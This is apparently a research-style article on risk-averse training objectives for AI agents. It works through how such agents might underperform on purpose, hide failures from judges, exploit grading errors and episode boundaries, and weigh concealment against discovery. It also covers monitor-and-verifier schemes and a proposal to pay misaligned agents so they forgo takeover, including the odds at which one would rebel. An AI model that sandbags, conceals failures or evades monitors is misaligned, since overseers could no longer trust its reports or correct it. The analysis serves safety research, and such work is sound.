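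A model that could give every answer exactly the right probability would therefore have the same best policy at every level of caution. That policy is also optimal if CVaR pools the values of G across prompts, since it already does as well as possible on each one. A real model with limited capacity and training can't perfect every answer, and α affects where its training effort goes. This may be useful, but it isn't a choice between a safe plan and a risky one. The database example involves such a choice because the agent can't control whether the reconstruction works, whereas a model writing a single answer could in principle control all of its own randomness.

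The third method applies a risk measure at each word fragment. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The paper's version, Ra-DPO, compares the probabilities that the trained model and a reference model give to each fragment the reference model might write next. It applies CVaR or the entropic measure to the logarithm of the ratio, then adds up the results over the answer. If it used the plain mean instead, this sum would be a standard measure of how far the trained model has drifted from the reference. Ra-DPO's risk measure therefore limits drift, and an answer can stay close to the reference and still get a terrible verdict.

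Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on film reviews, and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on a dataset of 170,000 conversations. Ra-DPO generally drifted less than a similar method without the risk measure, and it was about as good or better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. In a test of general answer quality, the better of its two versions won 55.7% of comparisons after a correction for length, against 44.7% for DPO and 53.0% for the best version without the risk measure. The paper is inconsistent about which model these methods were compared with. For film reviews, the CVaR levels ran from 0.95 to 0.99, which makes the risk measure close to the plain mean.

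All three methods treat the fitted preferences as correct. If a reward model gives a harmful answer a high score, RA-RLHF leaves that answer out of the tail, and lowering α won't bring it back in. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training against a learned score can produce answers that only look better. As a partial check, they used a different language model, Gemma 4 31B, to compare the answers. The specialized models' answers were preferred to the single model's in 49% to 56% of cases, so by this measure too they were about equally good. Liu and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work.

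## Where a risk-averse agent can exploit gaps in evaluation

An agent can behave in ways its developer would object to even if the learned scores match the judge's verdicts exactly. The judge's score and the risk measure both leave out information about the run, and the agent has no reason to respect distinctions that its objective omits. Some of the resulting gaps affect every trained agent, while others exist only because the agent is risk-averse. Except for results attributed to a named study, the calculations below are inferences from the objectives, not observations of trained agents.

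### No reason to do better than the threshold

In the database example, the plan to gamble is worth 5 under CVaR at level 0.5 whenever the good branch scores at least 9. When the database is up, the agent is therefore indifferent between a report that scores 10 and one that scores 100, and also indifferent to a lapse that lowers either score by one point. An agent that maximizes the mean would prefer the report that scores 100.

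The gap can widen during a long task. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) considers an agent that keeps earning positive rewards. Once the agent has earned enough to rule out a shortfall, every action that still avoids one is equally good under CVaR, so training no longer gives it a signal for choosing between them.

Ties can also arise before the agent has earned anything. In one example, an agent commits to one of several targets, and rewards are worth less the later they arrive. A nearer target is worth 2.5 for certain. The farthest is worth either 2.5 or about 3.33, with equal probability. CVaR at level 0.1 is 2.5 for both, although the farthest target is never worse and is better half the time.

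Moghimi and colleagues recommend giving the mean a small weight. With 10% mean and 90% CVaR, the plan to gamble in the database example is worth 5.25 if the good branch yields 10 and 9.75 if it yields 100. But the developer has to choose the weight carefully, because this agent would let the average on the bad branch fall from 5 to about 0.3 in order to raise the good branch from 10 to 100.

The "blindness to success" that Moghimi and Ku blamed for their landing agent's weaker results can also stop an agent from learning at all. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) named and explained the problem in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. The usual training method collects a batch of episodes, keeps the worst fraction α and adjusts the policy according to how far each of these scores lies below the edge of the tail. If more than a fraction α of the episodes tie for the lowest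 score, all the kept episodes lie exactly at the edge, so every adjustment is zero and the policy doesn't change. Greenberg and colleagues prove a bound on the chance of escaping this state. With 400 episodes per batch, α = 0.05 and a quarter of the episodes tied for the lowest score, the chance is less than one in 10 million over a million updates.

One demonstration uses a maze where the agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses a point per step, up to 32. The short route passes through a zone where, in 20% of episodes, the agent loses an average of 32 points to a guard. The long route has a lower mean score but a better CVaR at level 0.05. During standard CVaR training, the agent reached neither the target nor the guard in up to 90% of episodes and received the same low score in all of them, so it never learned to take the long route.

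Like RA-RLHF, the remedy starts training at α = 1 and gradually lowers α. It also trains the agent more often under difficult conditions, such as an expensive guard, which requires some control over the training environment. In the maze, a driving task and a server-allocation task, the resulting agents had a higher mean and CVaR than agents given standard CVaR training.

Later papers propose other ways to use the successful episodes. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a term based on quantiles, so that every episode contributes to learning. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines a risk-neutral policy with an adjustable part, because an agent may need caution in only some states. This combination could also give the agent some guidance where CVaR provides none.

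### Throwing points away

Some criteria give an agent a reason to do worse. Suppose an agent values a prospect at its mean score minus 0.2 times the variance, and it has an even chance of scoring 0 or 10. The mean is 5 and the variance is 25, so the prospect is worth 0. If the agent deliberately hands in work that scores 5 whenever it could have scored 10, the mean falls to 2.5, but the variance falls to 6.25, so the prospect is worth 1.25. A research assistant with this objective might leave a finding out of its best reports.

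With a coefficient of 0.2, raising an outcome that is already more than 2.5 points above the mean adds more to the variance penalty than to the mean. The agent therefore does best here by keeping exactly 5 points.

Only an agent that sticks to its original plan would throw the points away. A naive replanner, which re-evaluates once it can get 10 for certain, would keep all 10 because neither of its remaining options has any variance.

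Investors face a version of this problem. *Better than dynamic mean-variance* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2012) showed that an investor following a mean–variance strategy can sometimes set money aside without lowering the ratio of average gain to standard deviation for the rest, and connected this free cash flow with time inconsistency. However, *Complete markets do not allow free cash flow streams* (2015) proves that the free cash flow depends on the criterion and on whether the market is complete, meaning that investors can trade on every possible event. In a complete market, an investor can sell an unwanted surplus in advance and use the money to improve the bad outcomes. An agent that writes reports cannot make this trade, so the gap in its evaluation remains.

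Černý (2019), in *Semimartingale theory of monotone mean–variance portfolio allocation*, also calls the connection between giving money away and time inconsistency accidental. He explains the effect using a time-consistent criterion, the expected value of x − x²/2. This utility falls once x exceeds 1, so an investor above that level raises their utility by giving money away.

Černý analyses a remedy called monotone mean–variance, which assigns a prospect the highest mean–variance value it could have if some of the score were discarded. The even chance of 0 or 10 is then worth 1.25 whether or not the agent throws points away. This removes the incentive to do worse but leaves the agent indifferent between 5 and 10. Černý shows that the new criterion amounts to maximizing an expected utility that is flat above a level fixed at the start, much as CVaR does with its threshold.

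Wang and Chen (2025), in *Time-consistent portfolio selection with strictly monotone mean-variance preference*, study a version of mean-variance preference under which more is always better. It removes the indifference too, but it is still time-inconsistent, so they look for strategies that the investor's later selves would be willing to carry out. An agent never gains by discarding points under the mean, CVaR or the entropic measure.

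### Pass marks

A judge who only passes or fails each run creates a gap that every kind of agent can exploit. Suppose the pass mark in the database example is 7. When the database is down, the agent can hand in the short report, which would score 4 and fail, or try a reckless repair. The repair has a 10% chance of leading to a report that would score 9 and pass, and a 90% chance of destroying the database.

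If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the short report is worth no more than the disaster.

| | Chance of passing | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short report if the database is down | 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reckless repair if the database is down | 55% | 0.55 | 0.1 |

An agent that maximizes the mean and one that maximizes the static CVaR both choose the repair. Making the agent more cautious doesn't help, because a law-invariant risk measure depends only on the distribution of scores. There are only two possible scores, so the chance of passing determines that distribution, and the measure can't distinguish a near miss from a disaster. Lowering the CVaR level α only creates ties between the options. An agent that reapplies CVaR at level 0.5 during the outage values both options at 0, so it has no reason to avoid the repair.

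The obvious remedy is to use more grades, as in the multi-level feedback mentioned at the beginning, and three are enough here. If a disaster scores 0, a poor report 1 and a good report 2, handing in the short report has a mean score of 1.5 and a CVaR of 1, while the repair has a mean of 1.1 and a CVaR of 0.2.

Any scale with a lowest grade still fails to penalize further damage once an agent is certain to get that grade. If destroying a database earns the lowest grade, an agent that has done so can't lower its score by also deleting the backups. A developer could have the judge record the size of the damage, or could stop the run once the lowest grade is certain. The top of the scale causes a milder problem. Even an agent that maximizes the mean has no reason to improve work that already gets the highest grade.

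### Preferring predictable verdicts

Suppose an agent can write an original report, which scores 9 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2, or a routine report that always scores 6. The original report has a mean score of 7.6, so an agent that maximizes the mean writes it. But its CVaR at level α = 0.2 is only 2, so an agent that maximizes CVaR at that level writes the routine report. It would choose the original only if α were above about 0.47.

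Whether this is a fault depends on where the low scores come from. If one original report in five is bad, the agent is doing what the developer asked. But if all the original reports are equally good and one grader in five dislikes them, the agent has learned to avoid displeasing the harshest grader. It might, for example, leave out a true but controversial conclusion.

A developer can reduce the effect of graders' individual tastes by averaging several independent scores. With five graders per report, the CVaR of the original report's average score rises from 2 to about 5.75, and with seven it reaches about 6.07, just enough to beat the routine report. But averaging can also hide real harm to a fifth of the people affected.

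An experiment by Moghimi and colleagues suggests roughly how much a cautious agent may give up for a predictable result. A simulated investor starts with 100 units of wealth and chooses how to invest it over ten periods. Halfway through, it can buy a goal that costs 100 and is worth 1,000 points. At the end, it can buy another that costs 150 and is worth 2,000.

| Training criterion | Buys the early goal | Buys the late goal | Average points |
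|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24% | 77% | 1,782 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 99% | 1% | 1,007 |

The results are averages over three training runs without discounting. The uncertainty here comes from the market, so the cautious agent's choice is a legitimate response to its objective. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent would give up as much to avoid disagreement among judges, but static CVaR doesn't distinguish such disagreement from market uncertainty.

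### Rare grading errors

Suppose graders mistakenly give 1% of perfect work a 0 instead of a 1. The mean score falls from 1 to 0.99, but the CVaR at level 0.05 falls to 0.8, because the errors make up a fifth of the worst 5% of scores. An agent that maximizes this CVaR would then prefer flawed work that always scores 0.85 to perfect work that graders occasionally misjudge. The errors also affect a risk-neutral agent, but in this example only a twentieth as much.

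Shapiro and Li describe such errors as contamination of the probability distribution. If a share ε of the outcomes is replaced by a score κ, the new CVaR is at most (1 − ε) times the old one plus ε times κ, so a rare but extreme score can move it by any amount. The mean has the same weakness, so the theorem doesn't by itself show that risk aversion makes an agent more vulnerable to these errors. When scores lie between 0 and 1, contamination can lower the mean by at most ε and the CVaR by at most ε/α, so the two differ in how far they can fall.

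Value-at-risk is much more robust. In the example, the score at the edge of the worst 5% remains 1 until the error rate reaches 5%. But an agent using it would also ignore a real disaster that happens in 1% of episodes, however serious. Shapiro and Li note that some researchers regard CVaR's sensitivity as an advantage for this reason.

Another remedy is to have a second person check the lowest scores. If that person makes errors independently and at the same rate as the first grader, checking every 0 raises the CVaR from 0.8 to 0.998. This adds little work because few runs need a second check.

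Lenient errors matter just as much. Suppose 5% of episodes are disasters that should score 0, so that the true CVaR at level 0.05 is 0. If graders mistake one disaster in five for perfect work, the measured CVaR rises to 0.2. An agent could get the same gain by learning which disasters graders overlook. Rechecking only the lowest scores would miss these cases, so the developer would also need to check some of the high ones. Deliberately flipped labels, which Ni and Lai study, can likewise raise or lower the measured CVaR.

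### Where one episode ends

A cautious agent's choices can also depend on how the developer divides its work into episodes. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to gain 4 points or lose 1. Scored alone, it has a CVaR of −1 at level 0.5, so the agent refuses it. If the judge scores two such gambles together, the total is 8 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/2 and −2 with probability 1/4. The worst half of these outcomes averages 0.5, so the CVaR is positive and the agent accepts both gambles.

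Judging several jobs by their total is reasonable only if one person receives that total, as with reports for different users. Otherwise the agent takes a risk with each person that it would have refused in a separate episode. An agent that can choose when to report, or combine several jobs into one, can therefore change how much risk its objective allows.

A naive replanner does even worse. It accepts the first gamble because it intends to take both. After the first result, it looks only at the points it can still gain or lose and refuses the second gamble. It ends with 4 or −1, which has a CVaR of −1, so refusing both gambles would have been better by its original standard.

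A developer can remove the agent's influence over episode boundaries by fixing them in advance, ideally so that each episode covers the consequences for one person or group. The boundaries matter less under some criteria. An agent that maximizes the mean accepts each gamble wherever the boundaries fall. An entropic agent also makes the same choice for independent gambles however the developer groups them, accepting if β is below about 0.66 and refusing otherwise.

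### What the judge cannot see

So far, the judge has known what happened in the run. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what RLHF teaches an agent if the judge sees only part of it. In their model, the judge forms a belief about the rest and scores the run by its expected quality under that belief. The developer then trains the agent on these scores as if the judge had seen everything. A policy's apparent average is therefore

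true average + average overestimation − average underestimation.

Suppose the policy that looks best is not actually the best. It has a higher apparent average than the best policy but a lower true one, so it must make the judge overestimate its work more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy looks better by increasing overestimation, and *overjustification* when it reduces underestimation at the expense of the real result. They prove that at least one of the two must occur, assuming that the same run always produces the same observations.

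They illustrate both with an assistant that installs software. If the user is too trusting, training favours hiding the error messages from a failed installation. If the user is too suspicious, training favours long logs that prove the installation worked, although the user would rather not read them.

These results concern agents that maximize the mean. A risk-averse agent can have a reason to hide things even from a judge who is right on average. Suppose a task scores 10 if it succeeds, which happens 80% of the time, and 0 if it fails. If the judge can't see the result but knows the odds, every run gets an 8. A risk-averse agent prefers a certain 8 to a gamble with the same mean, so it would rather hide the result.

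| | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.2 | Entropic, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees the result | 8 | 0 | 7.05 |
| Judge knows only the odds | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Lang and colleagues point out that if the judge knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly, the judge's scores have the same average as the true ones. An agent that maximizes the mean then gains nothing by hiding the result, but a cautious agent does, because a judge who cannot tell good outcomes from bad gives both the same middling score. In general, replacing several scores with their average can raise CVaR and the entropic measure but never lowers them.

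The developer would no longer see any failures, though this wouldn't count as deceptive inflation because the apparent average stays the same. If hiding the result lowered the return by one point in every episode, an agent that maximizes the mean would not hide it. An agent that uses CVaR at level 0.2 still would, because it prefers a constant 7 to a tail of 0.

Risk aversion also affects what the agent most wants to hide or reveal. Lang and colleagues describe a policy that conceals bad luck and accepts a loss to reveal good luck, although it controls neither. Under CVaR, revealing good luck brings no benefit if the score is already above the threshold. The agent has more to gain from hiding failures and documenting ordinary successes that a suspicious judge might otherwise mark down.

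The risk of discovery can have the opposite effect. Suppose the task again succeeds 80% of the time and scores 10. If the task fails, the agent can admit it and score 4, or conceal the failure and score 10, with a 10% chance that the judge finds out and gives the agent −20 instead.

| | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.2 | CVaR, α = 0.1 | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits failures | 8.8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
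| Conceals failures | 9.4 | 7 | 4 | −2 |

Risk aversion makes this agent honest only if α is below 0.1. At α = 0.2, the failures make up the entire tail, so the agent weighs the chance of discovery exactly as a risk-neutral agent would. A naive replanner that reapplied level 0.2 after a failure would value concealment at −5 and admit the failure. As with the discarded points, an agent that keeps to its original plan does not necessarily behave better than one that replans.

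Risk aversion strengthens an agent's incentive to look good if the agent can reliably hide failures, and weakens it if discovery is likely enough and bad enough to dominate the agent's worst outcomes.

### Checking the run as well as the result

Looking at the whole trajectory can make discovery more likely. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train a second model, the monitor, to do this. The agent first completes the task and receives a score based on what the judge can see. The monitor then reads the full record and writes a critique of any deception it finds. A third model, the verifier, checks whether the record supports the critique. If it does, the monitor receives a reward and the agent receives a penalty.

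Li and colleagues prove that, with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the monitor reports all deception and the agent avoids it in every equilibrium. The result still holds with some verifier errors, as long as they are less than half the reward for a correct critique and the penalties still outweigh the gain from deception.

In tests on language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative in a role-playing task. It raised the rate of completing tasks without deception by 15.3% in a search task and 39.8% in a shopping task. The benefits remained when a weaker model monitored a stronger one.

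In the theory, the agent maximizes its average payoff, so a cautious agent may require a different penalty. In the example where the judge knows only the odds, any penalty would deter an agent that maximizes its average payoff, because it gains nothing by hiding the result. An agent that uses CVaR at level 0.2 gains 8 points by hiding it, so the penalty would have to lower its tail average by more than 8 points. A developer who sets the penalty from average scores could set it too low.

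Evaluators can also check the agent's work while it is still working. If they use these checks only as evidence for the final verdict, the agent still has one objective for the whole episode. In the example with the concealed failures, inspections that raised the chance of discovery from 10% to just over 20% would make honesty the better choice both for an agent that maximizes the mean and for one that uses CVaR at level 0.2.

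A check that comes with its own verdict and starts a new evaluation also splits one episode into several, which can make the agent refuse gambles it would have accepted as part of a longer task. In the database example, if the developer evaluated the time after the outage separately, using CVaR at level 0.5, the agent would hand in the short report. A developer who wants to see more of the run without changing how cautious the agent is should therefore add inspections without changing the unit of evaluation.

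### Feedback on each step

Scoring individual steps (process feedback) makes it harder for an agent to hide a bad step behind a good result, and it lets the judge tell a sensible attempt that failed from a reckless one. It doesn't remove the agent's indifference to how good outcomes are above a CVaR threshold, because that indifference depends on how the agent uses the scores.

More verdicts also create more opportunities for error. Suppose a run has 50 steps, all of them perfect, and the judge wrongly rejects each with a probability of 1%. The consequences depend on how the developer combines the verdicts:

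| | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict at the end | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Average of 50 step verdicts | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Run fails if the judge rejects any step | 0.61 | 0 |

Averaging the step scores reduces the effect of grading errors, provided the errors are independent, but it also lets 49 good steps hide a disastrous one. Failing a run if any step is rejected catches the disaster, but it also fails about 40% of perfect runs.

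MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), a training method proposed in 2025, keeps later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions. An overseer rates each action, taking its likely later effects into account, and training improves the action using only that step's feedback.

This method removes an incentive that an agent has when it is judged only at the end. If the agent disabled a log at the third step to hide a failure at the eighth, it would get no credit at the third step for the better final verdict. It would get credit for that step only if the overseer approved of disabling the log at the time. The method doesn't protect against a single action that misleads the overseer immediately, and it may miss good long plans whose early steps the overseer doesn't understand.

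Under MONA, time consistency also depends on the overseer, because the agent no longer optimizes a plan for the whole episode. In the database example, an overseer who considers the worst half of all episodes would approve of gambling during the outage. One who considers only the worst half of the outcomes still possible would approve of the short report. If the overseer takes the first view at the start and the second during the outage, the plan will change even though the agent has only done what the overseer approved at each step.

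## Exponential utility as a target for training AI agents

A developer can also make an agent cautious about something other than the judge's score. In the Forethought proposal mentioned at the beginning, published in June 2026, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill recommend giving agents exponential utility over resources such as money. The aim is for a misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from its developers', to accept modest pay instead of gambling on a takeover. Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem singles out the same family of utility functions.

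### Paying an agent not to rebel

The target utility function is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−βw)

where w is the agent's wealth, meaning what it owns plus the present value of the payments it expects. The main example uses β = 0.01 per dollar. (Thornley and MacAskill write α for this coefficient.)

Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of bringing the agent enormous wealth and otherwise leaves it with nothing. The developers promise the agent x dollars for cooperating, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. Utility never exceeds 1, so the expected utility of rebelling is at most 0.5. The expected utility of cooperating is 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once the offer reaches about $394. A risk-neutral agent would demand about 98% of what a successful rebellion would bring.

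The same formula gives the smallest sufficient offer for other levels of trust:

| Chance that the developers pay | Smallest sufficient offer |
|---|---|
| 50% | None |
| 50.1% | $622 |
| 51% | $394 |
| 60% | $180 |
| 90% | $82 |

If the agent discounts future payments by 10% a year, $394 today is worth the same as a wage of about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill advise paying tens or even thousands of times the minimum, partly to allow for errors in these estimates and partly because future AIs may deserve fair pay. They would also pay each running copy of a model separately, because a copy may not care about money paid to the others.

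The coefficient doesn't have to be exact. With β at one millionth per dollar, the necessary offer rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which a very capable system might still earn. But if β is too large, the agent can prefer a small, likely gain from stealing to a larger, less likely gain from cooperating. Given a 99% chance of stealing $10 or a 51% chance of receiving $394 for cooperating, it cooperates at β = 0.01 but steals when β is above about 0.072.

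### Caution about resources, not about the score

This is aversion to risk over resources, not over the judge's score. The score doesn't appear in u, so it affects the agent's choices only if the agent's pay depends on it or the agent cares about it for some other reason. RA-RLHF and the model with an adjustable α instead apply CVaR to the reward. Similarly, Prompt Risk Control, a 2024 method that Liu and colleagues describe, selects prompts using statistical upper bounds on the mean or CVaR of the loss. These methods can make harmful answers rarer, but they don't give an agent with other goals a reason to turn down a gamble for power.

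A developer could save money by paying the agent in points and training it to be cautious about them. Thornley and MacAskill reject this because the agent might also care about something else, such as making paperclips, and take risks to get it. Since money and computing power help with almost any goal, they conjecture that training an agent to be cautious about resources would shape its underlying goals too. If an agent wants as many paperclips as possible on average, and knows that each dollar always buys one more paperclip, it has no reason to be cautious about dollars. Training it to be cautious would have to change its goal, its beliefs or its rationality, and changing either of the last two would hurt its performance on other training tasks. The argument is plausible, but training might instead teach the agent a habit that applies only to explicit offers of money.

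### A payment rule that leaves the agent neutral about the score

An agent that is cautious about money can still be useful for risky work, in the same way that a hedge fund pays cautious traders so that they take risks with the fund's money. Suppose the developer wants the agent to maximize the average return R of its trajectories. The payment x should then make the agent's utility rise in a straight line with R:

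1 − exp(−βx) = a + bR

Solving for x gives the payment rule

x(R) = −(1/β) log(1 − a − bR)

The constant a sets the payment for a return of zero, and b sets how fast utility rises with the return. The developer must choose them so that 1 − a − bR is positive for every possible return R. With β = 0.01, a = 0 and b = 0.9, a return of 0.5 pays about $60 and a return of 1 pays about $230. The second half-point of return pays more than the first because each extra dollar adds less utility. The agent is indifferent between a sure return of 0.5 and an even chance of 1 or 0, because both give it an expected utility of 0.45.

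Thornley and MacAskill derive a version that pays after every step. Each payment raises utility by b times that step's reward, so the increases add up to b times the total return. Without discounting, the payment after a reward r is

P = −(1/β) log(1 − b · r · exp(βA))

where A is the agent's wealth just before the payment. Two rewards of 0.5 then earn $60 and $170, which matches the single payment of $230. If the agent starts with some wealth, a becomes the utility of that wealth, and x(R) gives the agent's final wealth instead of the payment alone.

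Payment-augmented reinforcement learning keeps the same rewards and learning algorithm, and changes only whether the agent sees how much it has earned. Suppose the agent can choose between a sure return of 0.55 and an even chance of 1 or 0. Ordinary training favours the sure return because its average is higher. But the sure return pays only $68, while the gamble pays $115 on average. Training therefore reinforces a choice that gives up money on average in exchange for certainty, as an agent with the target utility function would.

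However, this method has a weakness. The rule ranks policies exactly as the average return does, so an agent that ignores the money and wants only a high score would behave the same throughout training as one that cares about money in the intended way. Good performance under the rule therefore doesn't show that the agent has learned to care about money in that way, though this is an inference from the derivation.

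A second method, resource lottery training, offers the agent explicit gambles for real money or computing power, rewards the choice that the target function ranks higher, and pays out the result. The correct choice is sometimes the gamble. At β = 0.01, an even chance of $10 or nothing is worth about $4.88, so the agent should prefer it to a sure $4. If all the amounts are ten times larger, the agent should take the sure $40.

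Training with the payment rule also can't make an agent cautious if an episode has only two possible returns, because every agent that prefers more money will maximize the chance of the better one, as with pass marks. Thornley and MacAskill suggest letting the agent bet on its own success, and note that many training tasks already produce more than two returns because of adjustments such as penalties for long answers.

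In the database example, with b = 0.09 per point, the rule leads the agent to gamble both before and during the outage, as an agent that maximizes the mean would. At a flat rate of $25 a point, however, β = 0.01 per dollar would become 0.25 per point, above the crossover of about 0.13, so the agent would plan from the start to hand in the short report if the database is down.

A developer who wants the agent to be cautious about the score can build that caution into the payments. For example, utility could rise linearly up to a fixed threshold and stay constant above it. Maximizing expected utility then means minimizing the average shortfall below the threshold, as Bäuerle and Ott's planner does. The agent will follow the plan with the best static CVaR if the threshold is right for the task and the agent's own attitude to money really is exponential.

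### Would the agent keep these preferences?

Thornley and MacAskill argue that a sophisticated AI would have no obvious reason to abandon a preference for a 51% chance of $394 over a 50% chance of the whole universe, even though the preference seems foolish. An agent with exponential utility maximizes expected utility, so it won't accept a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss. If its probabilities are coherent, it also won't accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

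Exponential utility also avoids a common argument against caution. Many risk-averse agents would refuse a single favourable gamble but accept a thousand independent copies of it. Such an agent might conclude that it should accept each gamble, and many copies of an agent might reach the same conclusion together. An agent with exponential utility that refuses each gamble in an independent set also refuses the whole set.

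Like points already earned, the agent's current wealth doesn't affect its choices, and neither does future income that is independent of the options. A trainer can therefore reward the right choice without knowing how much the agent owns or expects, or whether it counts its copies' money as its own. The agent also doesn't become more willing to take risks as it gets richer, which is useful for safety.

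The independence condition can fail in practice. An agent that expects all its future wages from one company has an extra reason to accept a bet that pays out if that company fails. Repeated payments may not be independent of each other either, because a developer that breaks one promise may break them all.

The argument about trades applies to any agent that maximizes expected utility over total wealth, so it doesn't favor exponential utility in particular. The distinctive advantages of exponential utility are that the agent's choices between gambles don't depend on its wealth and that the argument from repetition has less force against it. Neither guarantees that an AI will keep the preference, since further training might remove it or the AI might come to value something else. Thornley and MacAskill say only that these preferences seem stable under reflection.

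### When later rewards count for less

Thornley and MacAskill's agent could still reverse its plans, because it discounts future payments and Marthe and colleagues' result on planning backwards doesn't cover discounting.

In the database example, suppose points lose half their value between the start and the outage, and the agent has β = 0.2. At the start, the agent treats the gamble on 9 or 1 as a gamble on 4.5 or 0.5, and the sure 4 as a sure 2.

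| When and how the agent evaluates | Gamble | Short report |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, in starting units, β = 0.2 | 2.11 | 2 |
| During the outage, in current units, β = 0.2 | 3.55 | 4 |
| During the outage, in current units, β = 0.1 | 4.22 | 4 |

The agent plans to gamble because exponential utility is less cautious about smaller stakes. If it re-evaluates during the outage in current units, the stakes are twice as large, so with the same β it hands in the short report instead. It has to halve β to keep to its plan. An agent that doesn't foresee this is a naive replanner, even though it never changed β.

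The same reversal can occur in Moghimi and colleagues' grid example with several targets. One target gives a reward of 40 or 10 with equal probability, and a more distant one gives a sure 20. With a discount factor of 0.8 per step and β = 0.5, the gamble is the best target at the start, worth 4.65 against 4.19 for the sure 20. After two moves, both targets are still within reach, but an agent that re-evaluates in current units values the gamble at 6.51 and the sure 20 at 6.55, so it switches to the sure 20.

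CVaR avoids this problem because halving all the scores halves every option's value, although its ranking of options reverses for other reasons. For criteria such as the entropic measure, Moghimi and colleagues have the planner track the time and the accumulated score, and convert every possible outcome back into starting units. They prove that planning backwards this way finds the best policy for any discount function that never increases, if the number of steps is fixed and known.

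Their experiments suggest that this kind of consistency can improve performance. On 50 Atari games, they compared two agents whose discounting was steep at first and then flattened out. One followed a single objective set at the start, and the other effectively restarted its discounting at every step. The consistent agent did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. It also did considerably better than an inconsistent agent that could also see the time. However, they did only three training runs per game, and they tested how agents discount delayed rewards, not degrees of risk aversion.

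Keeping to the original evaluation reduces safety. Moghimi and colleagues prove that, for smooth utility functions and bounded rewards, the agent's choices approach those of a risk-neutral agent as the accumulated discount factor shrinks over time. For the entropic measure, they also bound what the agent loses by switching to the plain mean after a given step. If rewards vary by at most one point, β is 0.2 and the discount factor is 0.9 per step, the loss from switching after 40 steps is at most about 0.0005 points.

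The same fading would affect the deals with misaligned agents. An agent that discounts money by 10% a year and sticks to its initial evaluation has to halve β about every seven years. The smallest offer it would accept, in dollars at the time of the offer, would then rise from $394 to about $770 after seven years and $46,000 after 50. An agent that always applies β = 0.01 to current dollars would still accept $394, but it would abandon some of its earlier plans. A developer might prefer this inconsistent agent.

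Thornley and MacAskill use both kinds of accounting. Their claim that a constant wage will secure cooperation at every moment fits an agent that keeps applying the same β to current dollars. But their payment rule measures all payments in starting dollars and increases later ones to offset discounting. If a dollar loses half its value between the two rewards of 0.5, the second payment rises from $170 to $341. At that second step, the rule is meant to make the agent indifferent between a sure reward of 0.25 and an even chance of 0.5 or 0, but an agent that applies the same β to current dollars would clearly prefer the sure reward. The difference is small over a short episode with little discounting, but a developer who wants to train long-term dispositions would have to choose one kind of accounting.

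### Objections and replies

A cautious agent might only delay a takeover attempt until it is nearly certain to succeed. Even if the agent were sure to receive $800 for cooperating, it would rebel if its chance of success were above 99.97%. Thornley and MacAskill accept that payments won't restrain an extremely powerful system, but they expect less powerful systems to come first, including earlier versions of the same system during training. Those systems would have reason to doubt their chances, since an apparent opportunity might be a test. People could pay them to help align their successors.

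A related worry is that cautious systems would never make the kind of clumsy, failed takeover attempt that might alert people to the danger. The proposed substitute is to pay an agent to reveal its goals, for example by letting it spend a modest sum as it likes. This could produce useful evidence without the risk of an early attempt succeeding, but a laboratory demonstration might persuade fewer people than a real attempt.

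Payment is also harder to use when nobody can tell good work from bad. If poor safety research has a 60% chance of earning a payment and good research has a 51% chance, raising the payment won't make the agent do good research. Thornley and MacAskill suggest auditing parts of the work in depth, having another AI criticize it, keeping the agent unsure how well people can judge it, or delaying payment until people can judge it. If the agent has to wait five years, the $394 rises to about $633. These measures work only if the agent thinks good work is more likely to be paid than bad work is, and more likely to be paid than rebellion is to succeed. An agent that is risk-averse about resources can be motivated with smaller payments, but the developer still depends on the judge's ability to recognize good work eventually.

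A rich agent also wouldn't necessarily stop working, even though an extra dollar adds almost nothing to its utility. Differences in utility describe only which gambles the agent prefers, not how hard it will work for a dollar. People relax when they are rich because they dislike effort, and Thornley and MacAskill think developers can probably avoid training AIs to care about effort. Training would then have to produce this indifference to effort as well as the attitude to risk.

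If $394 can buy an agent's cooperation, someone else might try to buy it too. But if the agent thinks an outsider is 50% likely to pay and the developer is 51% likely to, the outsider can't outbid the developer, even by offering the whole universe. Developers can build up a record of paying, and any outside offer might be one of their tests. A developer with a record of broken promises would be at the same disadvantage against an outsider the agent trusted more.

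Threats are more worrying than bribes because exponential utility has an upper limit but no lower one, so large losses can dominate the agent's decisions. In one of Thornley and MacAskill's examples, an agent gives up a near-certainty of any number of desirable paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 undesirable ones. It seems to follow that an outsider could influence the agent with a barely credible threat, if giving in would make the threatened disaster even slightly less likely.

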